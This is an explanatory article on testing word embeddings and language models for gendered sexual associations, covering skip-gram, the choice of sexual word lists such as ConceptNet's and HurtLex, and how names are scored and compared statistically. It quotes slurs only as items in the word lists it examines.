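# Testing whether language models and word embeddings tie men and women to different sexual terms and roles

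## What is being tested, and how a model learns sexual associations

Language programs learn how words are used from text, usually a very large amount of it. People write about men and women in different terms, including when the subject is sex. A program trained on this writing may learn the difference. For example, it may link women's names more closely than men's to sexual insults, or finish a story about a woman with something a man does to her. Researchers look for such links in word embeddings and language models. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from the words that occur near it. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and chatbots are language models with further training.

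Kulkarni and Wang (2017) ran an early test in *TFW, DamnGina, Juvie, and Hotsie-Totsie*, a study of internet slang. They found that female first names were closer than male ones to a short list of sexual and abusive words in an embedding learned from Urban Dictionary, an online dictionary written by its users. The same gap appeared in an embedding learned from Google News, so it was not due to slang alone.

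### From neighbouring words to numbers

The idea behind embeddings goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this in a standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is delicious sauteed with garlic and superb over rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in the same contexts.

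A computer can make the same guess by counting. It takes every occurrence of a word in a collection of text, looks at, say, the four words on either side, and records how often each neighbour appears. Every word then has a row of counts, and such a row is a vector, which is just a list of numbers. With only two neighbours to count, one can draw the vector as an arrow on paper. Here are some of the textbook's counts from Wikipedia, with the cosine similarity worked out for these two columns alone:

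| Word | Times near "pie" | Times near "computer" | Cosine similarity with "information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 2 | 0.006 |
| digital | 5 | 1,670 | above 0.999 |
| information | 5 | 3,325 | 1 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. For vectors v and w it is

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|),

where v · w, the dot product, comes from multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |v| is the length of the arrow. Arrows that point the same way have a cosine of 1, arrows at right angles 0, and opposite arrows -1. The arrow for "information" is about twice as long as the one for "digital", since "information" is the commoner neighbour of "computer", but the two run in almost the same direction. Dividing by the lengths is what keeps a word from looking similar to everything merely because it is frequent.

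Real count vectors have tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero. Embeddings squeeze the information into somewhere between 50 and 1,000 numbers, which have no plain meaning one by one. The best-known method is skip-gram. Its aim, as set out in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), is to find vectors that are useful for predicting the words around a given word. Computing that prediction in full means summing over the whole vocabulary, often 100,000 to 10 million words, for every step. The usual version therefore replaces it with a yes-or-no question, whether a given word is likely to occur near another, and goes as follows:

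1. Every word starts with random numbers.
2. The program reads through the text and takes each word with its real neighbours as genuine pairs ("apricot" with "jam"). It adds some false pairs by drawing words at random ("apricot" with "Tolstoy").
3. It estimates the probability that a pair is genuine as 1 / (1 + e^(-c·w)), where w is the vector of the word and c the vector of its supposed neighbour. A high dot product gives a probability near 1.
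4. It shifts the numbers slightly, so that genuine pairs get a higher dot product and false pairs a lower one.

After enough text the vectors are good at this task. Nobody wants the task itself, and the vectors are what researchers keep.

The procedure does not separate facts about fruit from the ways people habitually talk about women. Kulkarni and Wang used it to train vectors of 100 numbers on the example sentences in Urban Dictionary, where many first names have their own entries. The example for "debby" describes a girl whom "the guys are always checking" out. Training on sentences like that gives the name neighbours like those of a sexual word.

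Skip-gram gives every word two vectors, a target vector for when the program is looking at its neighbours and a neighbour vector for when it appears beside another word. Users often discard the neighbour vectors. In the remaining set, two words have similar vectors when they share neighbours, so a woman's name and a sexual insult can end up close together without ever appearing in the same sentence. The result also depends on the window, which is the number of words on each side that count as neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin report that with a window of two, the nearest words to "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools, while with a window of five they were words from the same story, such as "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". An embedding with a wide window may therefore put women's names near sexual words simply because its sources discuss women and sex together, regardless of what they say about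 either.

### Static embeddings and language models

Skip-gram gives each word a static embedding, a single vector that stays the same whatever sentence the word appears in. The word "easy" has the same vector when it describes an exam as when someone calls a woman easy. Since most of its uses describe things like exams and recipes, the vector will hardly reflect the sexual sense. GloVe and fastText, two other widely used embeddings, have the same limitation.

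A language model computes a new vector for each word in each sentence, so it can represent "easy" differently in the two cases. Its task is also harder than skip-gram's, which is to separate genuine pairs from false ones with a very simple classifier. A language model uses a neural network of many layers to predict the next word from all the words before it. This lets it generate text, so researchers can use a completion test, which static embeddings do not allow. They give the model an unfinished sentence about a man or a woman and examine how the model completes it.

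Word embeddings and chat models require separate evidence. The distance between two static word vectors reflects the text they were learned from fairly directly, although each vector combines all of a word's senses. A chat model's answers also depend on later training, in which developers discourage some kinds of answer. A chat model that declines to insult women may therefore still have learned the insults and whom they are used against.

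### Four questions that people run together

"Does the model sexualise women?" sounds like one question. It covers at least four, and a model can give a different result on each.

Counting can show a difference in the amount of sexual language used about men and women. For example, the words "sexy", "naked" and "affair" might occur near "she" twice as often as near "he" in a newspaper's articles, and this would be a difference even if none of the words were insults. *First Women, Second Sex* (2015) counted words in the opening overviews of Wikipedia biographies and grouped them into categories, one of them sexual. The biographies of men contained about a million distinct words and those of women fewer than 400,000, so raw totals would have been misleading. The study instead used relative frequencies and a measure of how much more often a word and a sex occur together than chance would produce.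 It also required cleaning by hand, because a search for words beginning with "virgin" also finds "Virginia". In an embedding, the equivalent test averages the cosine similarity between a set of male or female words and a sexual word list, meaning the set of words that the test treats as sexual.

The harshness of sexual terms is separate from how often they are used. A gossip column might mention the love lives of men and women equally often, but call the men players and the women sluts. Detecting that difference requires a measure of how bad the words are, which usually comes from human ratings. In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) found clusters of sexual content and of slurs specific to women among the 1,000 words most associated with women in GloVe and fastText. The top male words clustered around topics such as engineering, religion, sports and violence.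 Yet people's ratings of pleasantness were, on the whole, higher for female-associated words than for male-associated ones. Because many pleasant words can outweigh a cluster of slurs in an overall average, a test of sexual harshness would have to compare ratings within the sexual vocabulary only.

Men and women may also attract different kinds of sexual label. At a school, for example, the standard insult for a girl might be that she sleeps around, and for a boy that he is gay. If the two insults are equally common and equally nasty, a sexual word list that mixes both kinds will miss the difference. For instance, if a girl's name has a cosine similarity of 0.4 to words for promiscuity and 0.1 to words for homosexuality, and a boy's name has the reverse, both names average 0.25 over a list with as many words of each kind. Splitting the list and scoring each part separately avoids this problem.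 HurtLex, a multilingual lexicon of hurtful words, already sorts its entries into categories that include prostitution and homosexuality.

Static embeddings do worst at capturing sexual roles. A sexual role is the part a person has in a described sexual act, chiefly whether they act or are acted upon. If a novel always has men seducing women, the sexes occur near "seduce" equally often, and the word is no harsher for one than for the other. Skip-gram also doesn't capture who did what. It ignores the order of nearby words, so "Mark seduced Anna" and "Anna seduced Mark" produce the same training pairs. A test of roles has to identify the subject and object of each verb, or else give a language model a scene and see who it puts in each role.

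### The sexual double standard

Behind many of these tests stands an idea from the study of people. The sexual double standard is the practice of judging men and women differently for the same sexual behaviour, in its traditional form by excusing or admiring in a man what one condemns in a woman. Evidence supports a modest version of it. Weber and Friese (2024), in *Sexual (Double) Standards Revisited*, cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies in which people expected frequent sexual activity more of men and judged it more favourably in them, with an effect size of 0.25. (An effect size is a difference between two averages divided by the spread of the values, so this is a quarter of the spread.)

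Their own study asked 342 people in Germany how society would view a 25-year-old man or woman at seven levels of sexual activity, on measures such as number of partners and frequency of intercourse. Men got better ratings than women at high levels of activity, and women got better ratings at low levels. But the curve had the same shape for both, with the best ratings for moderate activity and poor ratings at the extremes. This pattern differs considerably from the slogan that society rewards men for sex and punishes women for it.

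Other studies find no double standard. Thomas, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual partner number and distribution over time affect long-term partner evaluation*, asked people in 11 countries how willing they would be to start a long-term relationship with someone who had had 4, 12 or 36 partners. Willingness fell steeply as the number rose, and men were no harsher than women. Kennair, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Sexual Double Standards and Hypocrisy in Partner Suitability Appraisals*, asked 923 people similar questions, as well as how they would judge a prospective partner for a male or female friend. They also found no traditional double standard for promiscuity.

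People may not report what they think, or may not know it. Thompson, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of the Implicit Endorsement of the Sexual Double Standard*, therefore used a test that infers associations from the speed of responses. Their 147 young American adults showed a stronger preference for sexual over neutral material after a barely noticeable male cue than after a female one. The double standard does not always favour men. Gómez-Berrocal, Moyano and colleagues (2022), in *Sexual double standard*, sorted 1,206 Spanish adults into types that included people whose double standard favoured women and people who held none.

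Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what participants were asked. The pooled difference that Weber and Friese cite was larger when participants were asked what society expects than when they were asked for their own evaluations, and choosing a partner for oneself is more personal still. Text on the internet is mostly talk about other people, so it may well express a stronger double standard than its writers apply in their own lives, though none of these studies measured that. A double standard means judging men and women differently for the same behaviour. Cosine similarity doesn't hold behaviour constant, so a female name's closeness to sexual words cannot by itself reveal a double standard.

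### Association, prejudice and harm

The term "sexual prejudice" can make a similarity score look like evidence of hostility. Psychologists often use it to mean negative attitudes toward someone because of their sexual orientation. *The Psychology of Sexual Prejudice* defines it this way and recommends it over "homophobia", which suggests a particular motive. Kulkarni and Wang instead use it for a word's mean cosine similarity to every word on a sexual word list, which includes insults for promiscuous women and gay men as well as "sexy", "nude" and "porn". A name can therefore score high without any hostility, whether toward someone's orientation or anything else.

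A score is evidence of an association in the text, and so of how people write, only if artefacts of the method have been ruled out. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) found that in GloVe the 3,000 or so most frequent words tended to score as male and rarer words as female. A rare sexual word might therefore score as female just because it is rare.

An association in text is not enough to show prejudice. Newspapers that report sexual assaults on women place female words near sexual and violent ones, though their reporters may not think badly of the victims at all. Hauser and Schwarz (2022), in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, demonstrate the difference with the verb "cause". People rate it as neutral, at 5.1 on a scale from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant). But the words that most often follow it include "death", "problems" and "damage",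 and it comes out as clearly negative in an embedding. Showing prejudice requires evidence of an evaluation. For example, writers might think worse of women than of men for the same conduct, or a language model might generate a condemnation of a woman in a story but excuses for a man when only the character's sex has changed.

Word associations may bias readers over time. In experiments by Hauser and Schwarz, participants briefly saw a verb and then classified something else as good or bad. They classified bad things more easily after openly negative verbs, and also after neutral verbs that usually appear with negative words, such as "cause". Other neutral verbs did not have this effect. If words about women work like "cause", then reading many sentences that pair women with sexual insults could foster a bias that readers would disown. This is a reason to care about associations, but the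 experiments used ordinary verbs and did not test how participants judged women.

An association causes harm only if someone uses the model, the association changes a decision or a text, and someone is worse off as a result. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), a study of gender bias in embeddings, argues that even a flattering link can do damage. If "attractive" draws female words away from "professional", a program that ranks job applicants by their closeness to "professional" will rank women lower. Confirming this mechanism would require running such a ranking and comparing the results for men and women with the same qualifications. The mechanism does not require prejudice at any step. A web filter that blocks pages close to sexual vocabulary could hide a clinic's advice for women simply because female words often appear near sexual ones in the training text.

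## Choosing the sexual words

A test of sexual associations needs a list of sexual words, and the choice of words can determine the result. In almost any collection of English text, "pregnant", "lingerie" and "rape" would probably be more strongly associated with women's names, while "erection", "pimp" and "womanizer" might be more strongly associated with men's names in an embedding trained on the same text. Researchers get their lists in roughly four ways. They borrow someone else's short list, use a lexicon that already sorts its words into categories, rely on the topic labels in a slang dictionary, or start from a few words and add their neighbours in an embedding.

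### Eleven words from ConceptNet

A short borrowed list takes no work to compile, and readers can check every word on it. Kulkarni and Wang took their list from the code repository of ConceptNet 5, a database of words and the relations between them, whose developers also publish word embeddings. The list consists of slut, whore, shrew, bitch, faggot, sexy, fuck, fucked, nude, porn and cocksucker.

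ConceptNet's developers used such words for a different purpose, to weaken stereotypes in the embeddings they released in April 2017. They gave their reasons in *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a page of ConceptNet blog posts. Much of the web is pornography, so an embedding trained on web pages learns sexual associations for words like "girlfriend", "teen" and "Asian". Many of the associated terms, such as "slut", are degrading, and the developers wanted to keep the embedding from tying people to them because of gender, ethnicity, age or sexual orientation.

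A mixed list works well enough for this kind of correction, because one can push words for people away from both "porn" and "slut" without asking how the two differ. It works less well for measurement, because an average over the list hides which words produced it. ConceptNet's developers mostly kept correction and measurement separate, and checked the adjusted embedding on different words from those they had used to find the bias. Their program for these checks, *bias.py*, includes "slut" as one of 16 words for detecting ethnic stereotypes, along with "lazy", "criminal" and "genius". For each word, the program finds the ethnic group with the strongest association and compares that association with the average over all groups.

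Here are the eleven words by kind:

| Kind | Words |
|---|---|
| Sexual insults to women | slut, whore, bitch |
| Insult to women that is not sexual | shrew |
| Insults to gay men | faggot, cocksucker |
| Sexual words that do not specify a sex | sexy, nude, porn, fuck, fucked |

"Shrew" is not a sexual word, since it means a bad-tempered woman or a small animal that looks like a mouse. "Bitch" is arguably not one either, because people often use it for a woman they find spiteful. "Fucked" frequently means broken or in trouble. The list also has no word for a promiscuous man.

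Mixing kinds of words can also make a difference look broader than it is. Suppose a woman's name has a cosine similarity of 0.4 to each of the four insults to women and 0.1 to each of the other seven words, while a man's name has 0.1 to all eleven. The averages are 0.21 and 0.10, so the woman's name scores about twice as high, although it is no closer than the man's to "sexy", "nude" or "porn". Someone who sees only the averages could easily conclude that the text links women more closely to sexual words of every kind.

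Short lists also miss many words. In ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a 2017 tutorial, the developer writes that counting words from a list of positive and negative terms is no more biased than whoever made the list. But the count misses every word left off the list, and the list has to be edited by hand to suit new text. Both drawbacks apply to sexual words, because the vocabulary is large and changes quickly.

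### Lexicons with categories

HurtLex is much larger than the ConceptNet list, and its words are already sorted by category. It grew out of *Le parole per ferire* ("words to hurt"), a list of more than 1,000 Italian words that the linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled for a parliamentary committee on intolerance and hate. De Mauro divided the words into 17 categories, from ethnic slurs to plants and animals. Four categories concern sex directly: male genitalia (7.07% of the list), prostitution (5.01%), female genitalia (2.78%), and homosexuality (2.78%). Together they contain about 200 words.

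In 2018 Bassignana, Basile and Patti, in *Hurtlex*, described how they turned this list into a lexicon for 53 languages:

1. They extracted 1,138 entries and removed duplicates, along with words that hurt only as part of an idiom. This left 1,072.
2. They looked up every sense of each word in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary that links words to their meanings.
3. Annotators judged each sense separately. The Italian word "finocchio", for example, is the name of a metro station in Rome, the word for fennel and an offensive term for a gay man.
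4. They discarded the inoffensive senses and had BabelNet translate the rest.

The senses were difficult to judge. Two experts labelled a sample of 200 senses as not offensive, neutral or offensive, and agreed on 87.6% of them. Bassignana and her co-workers then split the neutral label in two, to separate words that insult only by metaphor from words like "criminal", whose main sense is negative without being an insult. Two other experts agreed on only 61% of items under the new scheme. Their most common disagreement, 43% of the total, was over whether a harmless literal meaning had an insulting use. The lexicon therefore has a conservative version, which contains translations of offensive senses only, and an inclusive version, which adds the doubtful senses.

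The conservative version seems the better basis for a sexual word list, because metaphors often lose their meaning in translation. The Italian word for fennel is also an insult for a gay man, but English "fennel" only means the vegetable. If "fennel" ends up in the English list, the test will measure how close men's names are to a cooking term instead of a sexual one.

There is some evidence that the categories pick up hostility to women. In a 2018 competition to detect misogynous tweets, a team from the University of Turin tried different subsets of HurtLex. Bassignana and colleagues report that the most informative categories were prostitution, male and female genitalia, and disability, and that the team's classifier came first at spotting misogyny in English and Spanish. But a category only helps when people use its words, and the same categories were nearly useless on 6,008 Italian tweets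 about immigrants and ethnic minorities. Only 0.3% of those tweets contained a word from the prostitution category, and the count registered none with a word for female genitalia.

HurtLex is based on De Mauro's collection of hurtful words, so it is not a guide to neutral or friendly sexual vocabulary. Its labels also group together words that differ in tone. Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021) used HurtLex in *HONEST* to examine how language models complete sentences about men and women. They counted "he is gay" as a hurtful completion, though they concede that such a sentence is not necessarily hurtful. A list made from the homosexuality category therefore measures mentions of homosexuality as well as contempt for it.

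Nozza and her co-authors also found that HurtLex mostly lists only the masculine form of Italian insults that can apply to either sex. Italian nouns and adjectives often have a masculine and a feminine form, but HurtLex has "buffone", "cretino" and "zotico" (clown, moron and lout) without "buffona", "cretina" and "zotica". In a static embedding, "cretino" and "cretina" have separate vectors, and the masculine form will tend to occur with masculine words. A list of masculine forms is therefore likely to be closer to words for men because of grammar alone. Adding the missing forms by hand solves this. Reducing every word in the text to its dictionary form before training the embedding also solves it, but removes gender marking that the test might need.

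Psychologists use a lexicon called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which comes with a program that calculates the share of a text's words in each category. The tutorial *LIWC* lists the categories of the 2007 dictionary, which include "sexual", "body", "health" and "ingest". LIWC does not subdivide the sexual category, so it cannot separate insults to women from insults to gay men or from clinical terms. Its entries include word stems as well as whole words. The *LIWC2015 Development Manual* (2018) gives the example of "hungr*", which matches "hungry", "hungrier" and "hungriest". Stems avoid the need to list every form of a word, but they can also match unrelated words. An entry "sex*", for instance, would match "sextet" as well as "sexy" and "sexual".

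Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, showed that LIWC's word lists work in embedding tests. They replaced the short hand-made lists of an earlier study with whole LIWC categories, such as work, family, and positive and negative emotion. They did not test the sexual category, but it can be used in the same way. With the earlier study's names, men's names were closer to work and women's to family. When they switched to a much larger set of names from a baby-name website and changed nothing else, the difference almost disappeared. Results from a short list of sexual words may likewise depend on which words are chosen.

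Two word lists hosted by the University of Helsinki divide sexual vocabulary further. Researchers picked the words by hand from slang dictionaries, a website of embarrassing autocorrections and the sexuality section of a general word database. One list has 184 words that are taboo in themselves, and the other has 514 that are harmless except in certain uses. Nearly three-quarters of the words are therefore like "easy", whose static vector hardly reflects its sexual sense.

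### Topic labels from a slang dictionary

No standard lexicon keeps up with slang, but Urban Dictionary labels some of its entries by topic. Kulkarni and Wang trained a classifier on these labels to sort the unlabelled entries. The ten topics are sex, drugs, music, names, college, sports, internet, religion, food and work. Sex and drugs are the largest.

The classifier uses Kulkarni and Wang's 100-dimensional skip-gram vectors. To label a new word, it finds the five labelled words with the nearest vectors and picks the most common topic among them. If three of the five are labelled sex, one drugs and one food, it labels the new word sex, with a probability of 0.6.

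Many slang words belong to none of the ten topics, but a classifier like this one would still label them. Kulkarni and Wang therefore had the program reject a word unless its confidence score, for example the highest probability among the topics, exceeds a threshold that the researcher sets by hand. The word in the example would count as sexual with a threshold of 0.5 but get no label with 0.7. The rule correctly rejected "billion", "dragons" and "terrorism".

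On 200 words that the researchers labelled themselves, the classifier reached a weighted F1 score of 63.22, against 13.45 for guessing topics in proportion to how common they are. F1 combines precision, the share of the words given a label that deserve it, with recall, the share of the words deserving a label that get it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A precision of 60% and a recall of 67%, for instance, give an F1 of about 63. The weighted score averages F1 over the topics, giving more weight to topics with more test words. A score of 63.22 is far better than guessing, but the classifier still makes many errors. The score covers all ten topics and was measured before the rejection rule was applied. Kulkarni and Wang say that the classifier did well on sex and badly on food and religion, but they don't give a separate score for sex.

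Kulkarni and Wang then ran the classifier with the rejection rule on 11,000 unlabelled words. The top words for sex include "penis" and "foreskin", but also "tooth", "finger", "entrails" and "facial hair". "Finger" has a sexual use as a verb, and Kulkarni and Wang count "entrails" as a success, but "tooth" is hard to justify. The classifier has probably learned, in part, to recognise words for the body, because so many of the body words in Urban Dictionary are labelled as sex. A stricter threshold might not remove such errors, since the study picked these out as top words.

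Some of these errors are worse than others for a test comparing men and women. "Tooth" would mainly add noise and make a real difference look smaller, while "facial hair" would skew the whole list towards men. Anyone who uses the classifier's output as a sexual word list should check it first, especially for words with an obvious link to one sex.

### Growing a list from a few words

One can also start with a handful of clearly sexual words, called seeds, and add the words nearest to them in an embedding, instead of relying on labels. The same method works for gendered word lists. *Debiaswe*, the code published with *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, includes a program that starts from seeds such as "king" and "she" and learns a much larger list of gender-specific words. Bassignana and colleagues suggest a similar method for adding words to HurtLex. Expanding a list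 this way finds misspellings and new slang that an editor might not think of.

A word's neighbours in an embedding need not share its meaning, as ConceptNet's examples show. If pornographic pages in the training data cause an embedding to place "girlfriend" and "teen" close to "slut", then expanding a list of sexual words with the neighbours of "slut" may add "girlfriend". Women's names will be close to "girlfriend", so the test would find them close to sexual words partly because the list contains an ordinary word for a woman.

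It helps to take the neighbours from a different embedding than the one under test, although two embeddings trained on web text may well share the same bias. A person still has to read the candidates and accept words only for their meaning. Each kind of word can also have its own seed words and its own list. If the neighbours of "nude" and "whore" are on separate lists, a wrongly included word affects only one of them.

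### Words that already mean a woman

Even a clean list has a circularity problem, because some sexual words are gendered by definition. "Slut" means a promiscuous woman, so it will occur with "she" and "her" for the same reason that "aunt" does, and it will be close to female words in nearly any English embedding. If a test using such words finds that sexual words are closer to women, part of that result follows from the definitions of the words chosen.

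*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* distinguishes words that are female by definition, such as "queen", from words that are female only by stereotype, such as "receptionist". An embedding should place "queen" near "she", but if it also places "receptionist" there, it has picked up a social pattern. Among the eleven ConceptNet words, "slut", "whore", "bitch" and "shrew" belong to the first group, and "sexy", "nude" and "porn" to the second.

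Using names only partly avoids the problem. "Emily" does not mean a promiscuous woman, but "Emily" and "slut" both often appear near "she" and "her", which draws their vectors together. A simple control is to run the same test on female words unrelated to sex. Suppose women's names are 0.12 closer to "slut" than men's names are. If they are also 0.12 closer to "niece" and "actress", the gender in the meaning of "slut" may well explain the whole gap. If the gap for "niece" is only 0.05, something besides gender also contributes to the gap for "slut".

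English has many insults for sexually active women and few for men. An embedding that shows this imbalance reflects a real feature of the language, so one could object that the circularity is itself a finding. This is a good objection, but it concerns the vocabulary, and the imbalance can be established by counting words, without an embedding.

Stanley (1977), in *The Prostitute*, counted English terms for promiscuous women and men. Later writers usually quote the totals as 220 for women and 22 for men. Eleven words drawn at random from those terms would include, on average, ten for women and one for men, so a researcher can produce a lopsided list just by sampling the language faithfully, without being careless or prejudiced. Nozza and colleagues, who cite Stanley, write that terms for promiscuous women outnumber those for men in all six of their languages (English, Italian, French, Portuguese,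 Romanian and Spanish). They add that insults for gay men are more common than insults for lesbians, so a list of insults about homosexuality leans towards men instead.

Stanley's totals count distinct terms, not how often people used them. Twenty obscure words for a promiscuous woman may matter less in a text than one popular word for a promiscuous man. But a sexual prejudice score also gives each listed term equal weight, so ten rare insults count ten times as much as one common insult.

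### What to do about gendered words

The simplest remedy is to drop every word whose definition specifies a sex. These words should be identified with a dictionary, because using the embedding to identify them would make the test circular again. Dropping them reduces the ConceptNet list to "sexy", "nude", "porn", "fuck" and "fucked". If women's names still score higher on these five, the difference reflects how the words are used rather than how they are defined. But the test then measures only the amount of sexual language and can no longer detect that a text calls women whores, which is often what one wants to know.

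Pairing male and female terms lets the test keep insults whose definitions specify a gender. For each word for a promiscuous woman, the list has one for a promiscuous man, and the test compares the gaps. If women's names are 0.20 closer than men's to "slut", and men's names are 0.20 closer than women's to "womanizer", the text links each sex to its own term equally strongly. A list with only "slut" would have shown a large gap against women.

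However, good pairs of male and female terms are scarce. In *loose woman*, an entry in a guide to fair language, Maggio points out that English has no expression "loose man", although a loose woman must have a partner. Sometimes the male form exists but means something else. Maggio writes in *tramp (woman)* that a male tramp is only a vagrant. "Womanizer" is a doubtful match for "slut" because it is less crude and some people use it with a hint of admiration.

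The two words in a test pair in *bias.py* can differ widely in meaning. The pairs come from a study in which crowd workers judged whether word pairs reflected a gender stereotype. ConceptNet kept a pair if workers had rated it biased at least twice, and at least three times as often as they had rated it appropriate. "Whore" was paired with "coward", and "nude" with "shirtless". Such pairs work for checking whether an adjusted embedding still carries stereotypes, but they would not work as a balanced sexual word list, because only one word in each pair is plainly sexual.

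The remaining option is to keep all the sexual words but report a separate score for each kind. Readers can then decide how much weight to give to words that are female by definition. Research on removing bias supports this approach indirectly. Sedoc and Ungar corrected embeddings more accurately when they split mixed word lists into more uniform subsets and combined the results afterwards. They did not study sexual words, but a mixed list blurs a measurement for much the same reason.

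Separate scores are less stable because each rests on fewer words. In a group of two, one ambiguous word determines half the score. Sorting the words also takes judgement, and the 61% agreement on HurtLex's finer labels suggests that careful people will disagree about it. Even so, reporting separate scores is the best general policy, because readers can calculate a combined average from them but cannot recover them from a published average. Where decent pairs exist, they fit inside the separate groups. Words that do not specify a sex form their own group, and its score is the same as if all the other words had been dropped.

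### Sorting a short list

A test of a word embedding trained on English news might start with ten candidate words: whore, prostitute, womanizer, gay, lesbian, nude, porn, tramp, finger and shrew. For each word, the researcher checks whether most of its uses in news are sexual or concern sexual orientation, and whether its definition specifies a sex.

| Word | Mostly about sex or orientation? | Does the definition specify a sex? | Group |
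|---|---|---|---|
| nude | yes | no | general |
| porn | yes | no | general |
| prostitute | yes | no | general |
| whore | yes | female | promiscuity |
| womanizer | yes | male | promiscuity |
| gay | yes | no | orientation |
| lesbian | yes | female | orientation |
| tramp | no | only in the sexual sense | left out |
| finger | no | no | left out |
| shrew | no | female, for a person | left out |

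"Prostitute" is the hardest case. Most readers will picture a woman, but men can be prostitutes too, so the link to women comes from usage and the test should detect it. Because the word names a kind of person, unlike "nude" and "porn", it would be sensible to calculate the general score with and without it. "Gay" is also awkward because it covers both sexes by definition but refers mostly to men when it stands next to "lesbian". Neither "gay" nor "lesbian" is an insult, so this group measures how often the news links men and women to homosexuality. A test of contempt would need a separate group of slurs. "Tramp" might be restored in a test on song lyrics or slang, where its sexual sense is more common.

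Each group is now too small to score. One could extend the promiscuity group with words from HurtLex's prostitution category and their male counterparts, listing separately any words that have none. Two people should sort the additions independently before anyone calculates a similarity, because it is tempting to reclassify a word after seeing which way it moves the result.

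## Scoring names against a list of sexual words

The simplest test is to measure how close people's names are to the words on a list of sexual words, and to compare women's names with men's.

### The sexual prejudice score

As a formula, the sexual prejudice score of Kulkarni and Wang for a word w and a list L is

S(w) = (1 / |L|) × Σ cos(w, c),

where the sum runs over every word c in L, and |L| is the number of words in L. With their eleven-word list, one adds up eleven cosines and divides by eleven.

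Here is an example with three list words and two names. The cosines are invented.

| List word | Female name | Male name | Gap (female minus male) |
|---|---|---|---|
| slut | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| faggot | 0.22 | 0.34 | -0.12 |
| nude | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| **Mean** | **0.34** | **0.28** | **0.06** |

The overall gap of 0.06 depends heavily on single words. The woman's name is much closer than the man's to "slut", clearly further from "faggot", and about as close to "nude". Without "slut", the woman's name averages 0.28 and the man's 0.32, so the gap reverses. Without "faggot", the original gap grows to 0.15.

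Some related scores lose even more detail through averaging. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) examines mean average cosine distance, which averages first over the words in each stereotype list and then over all the lists and all the people-words. In one data set, this reduces 15 people-words and 11 stereotype words, in separate lists for Jews, Christians and Muslims, to a single number. That number is practically the same regardless of which stereotype belongs to which religion. The sexual prejudice score at least keeps men's and women's names separate, and a researcher can easily publish the gap for each list word next to the average.

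A little geometry explains how the score behaves. Shrink every vector to length 1, which leaves the cosines unchanged, and let m be the average of the list vectors. Then

S(w) = w · m = |m| cos(w, m).

The whole list therefore acts as one arrow, and the score depends on how far a name points along it.

No name can score higher than |m|, which is below 1 unless all the list words point in exactly the same direction. For eleven words, this maximum is about 0.67 if the average cosine between them is 0.4, and about 0.52 if it is 0.2. A score of 0.34 can therefore be judged high or low only by comparing it with the scores of other names in the same embedding.

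### From single scores to a comparison

A comparison of men and women takes five steps:

1. Choose a set of first names that have vectors in the embedding.
2. Assign each name a gender.
3. Calculate the sexual prejudice score of each name.
4. Average the scores of the female names and of the male names, and subtract one average from the other.
5. Test whether a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

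The choice of names can change the result. Sutton and colleagues, as described earlier, saw a difference between men's and women's names almost disappear when they switched to a larger set. Researchers often use popular names. *Profiling Bias in LLMs* (2024), which looks for stereotypes in language models, uses 100 female and 100 male names from the most popular in the United States over the last century, such as Mary and James. Because a language model gives a word a different vector in each sentence, the study puts every name into neutral sentences like "This is Mary" and averages the results. It scores names separately from words like "she" and "grandfather" because the two kinds of word can have different average scores for reasons unrelated to gender.

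Birth records also show how strongly people associate a name with one sex. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in hiring, used US records since 1910 to find neutral names. It dropped any name whose shares of girls and boys differed by more than 50 percentage points, so it would keep a name given to 70% girls and 30% boys but not one given to 80% and 20%. The most common remaining names include Jordan, Jessie and Casey. A sexual association test could use such names as a middle group, which should score between the clearly female and clearly male names if closeness to sexual words follows gender.

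For the last step, researchers commonly use a t-test, which divides the gap by the amount it would typically vary if one drew new names:

t = (female mean − male mean) / √(s²_f / n_f + s²_m / n_m),

where s is the standard deviation of the scores in a group, n the number of names in it, and the letters f and m stand for female and male. A t above about 2 or below about -2 counts as statistically significant by the usual standard.

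With thousands of names, even a tiny gap between the average scores of women's and men's names can be statistically significant, so a significant result should be reported with an effect size. For example, if there are 2,500 names of each sex, the standard deviation is 0.10 in both groups, and women's names average 0.01 higher, t is about 3.5. A gap that large would come up by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. But the effect size is only 0.1, and a randomly chosen woman's name would score higher than a randomly chosen man's name only about 53% of the time. With a gap of 0.06, it would do so about 66% of the time.

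This test also treats the sexual word list as fixed, although another researcher might have chosen other words. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, dealt with the same problem in a score for gender bias in occupations. They repeatedly drew new word lists at random from the original ones and recalculated the score each time. Text from a Reddit forum about politics scored as more biased than text from one about pictures, but the difference was well within what a change of words could produce (p > 0.5). A forum about programming still scored higher than the politics forum (p < 0.001). This check is at least as necessary for a list of eleven sexual words, since each word makes up 9% of the score.

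### The 2017 study of Urban Dictionary

Kulkarni and Wang collected their slang from Urban Dictionary in July 2017. They took up to ten definitions of each word, with example sentences and user votes. They kept only material with at least 100 votes, to remove rare and short-lived words. This left 128,807 words with 328,170 definitions, written between 1999 and 2017.

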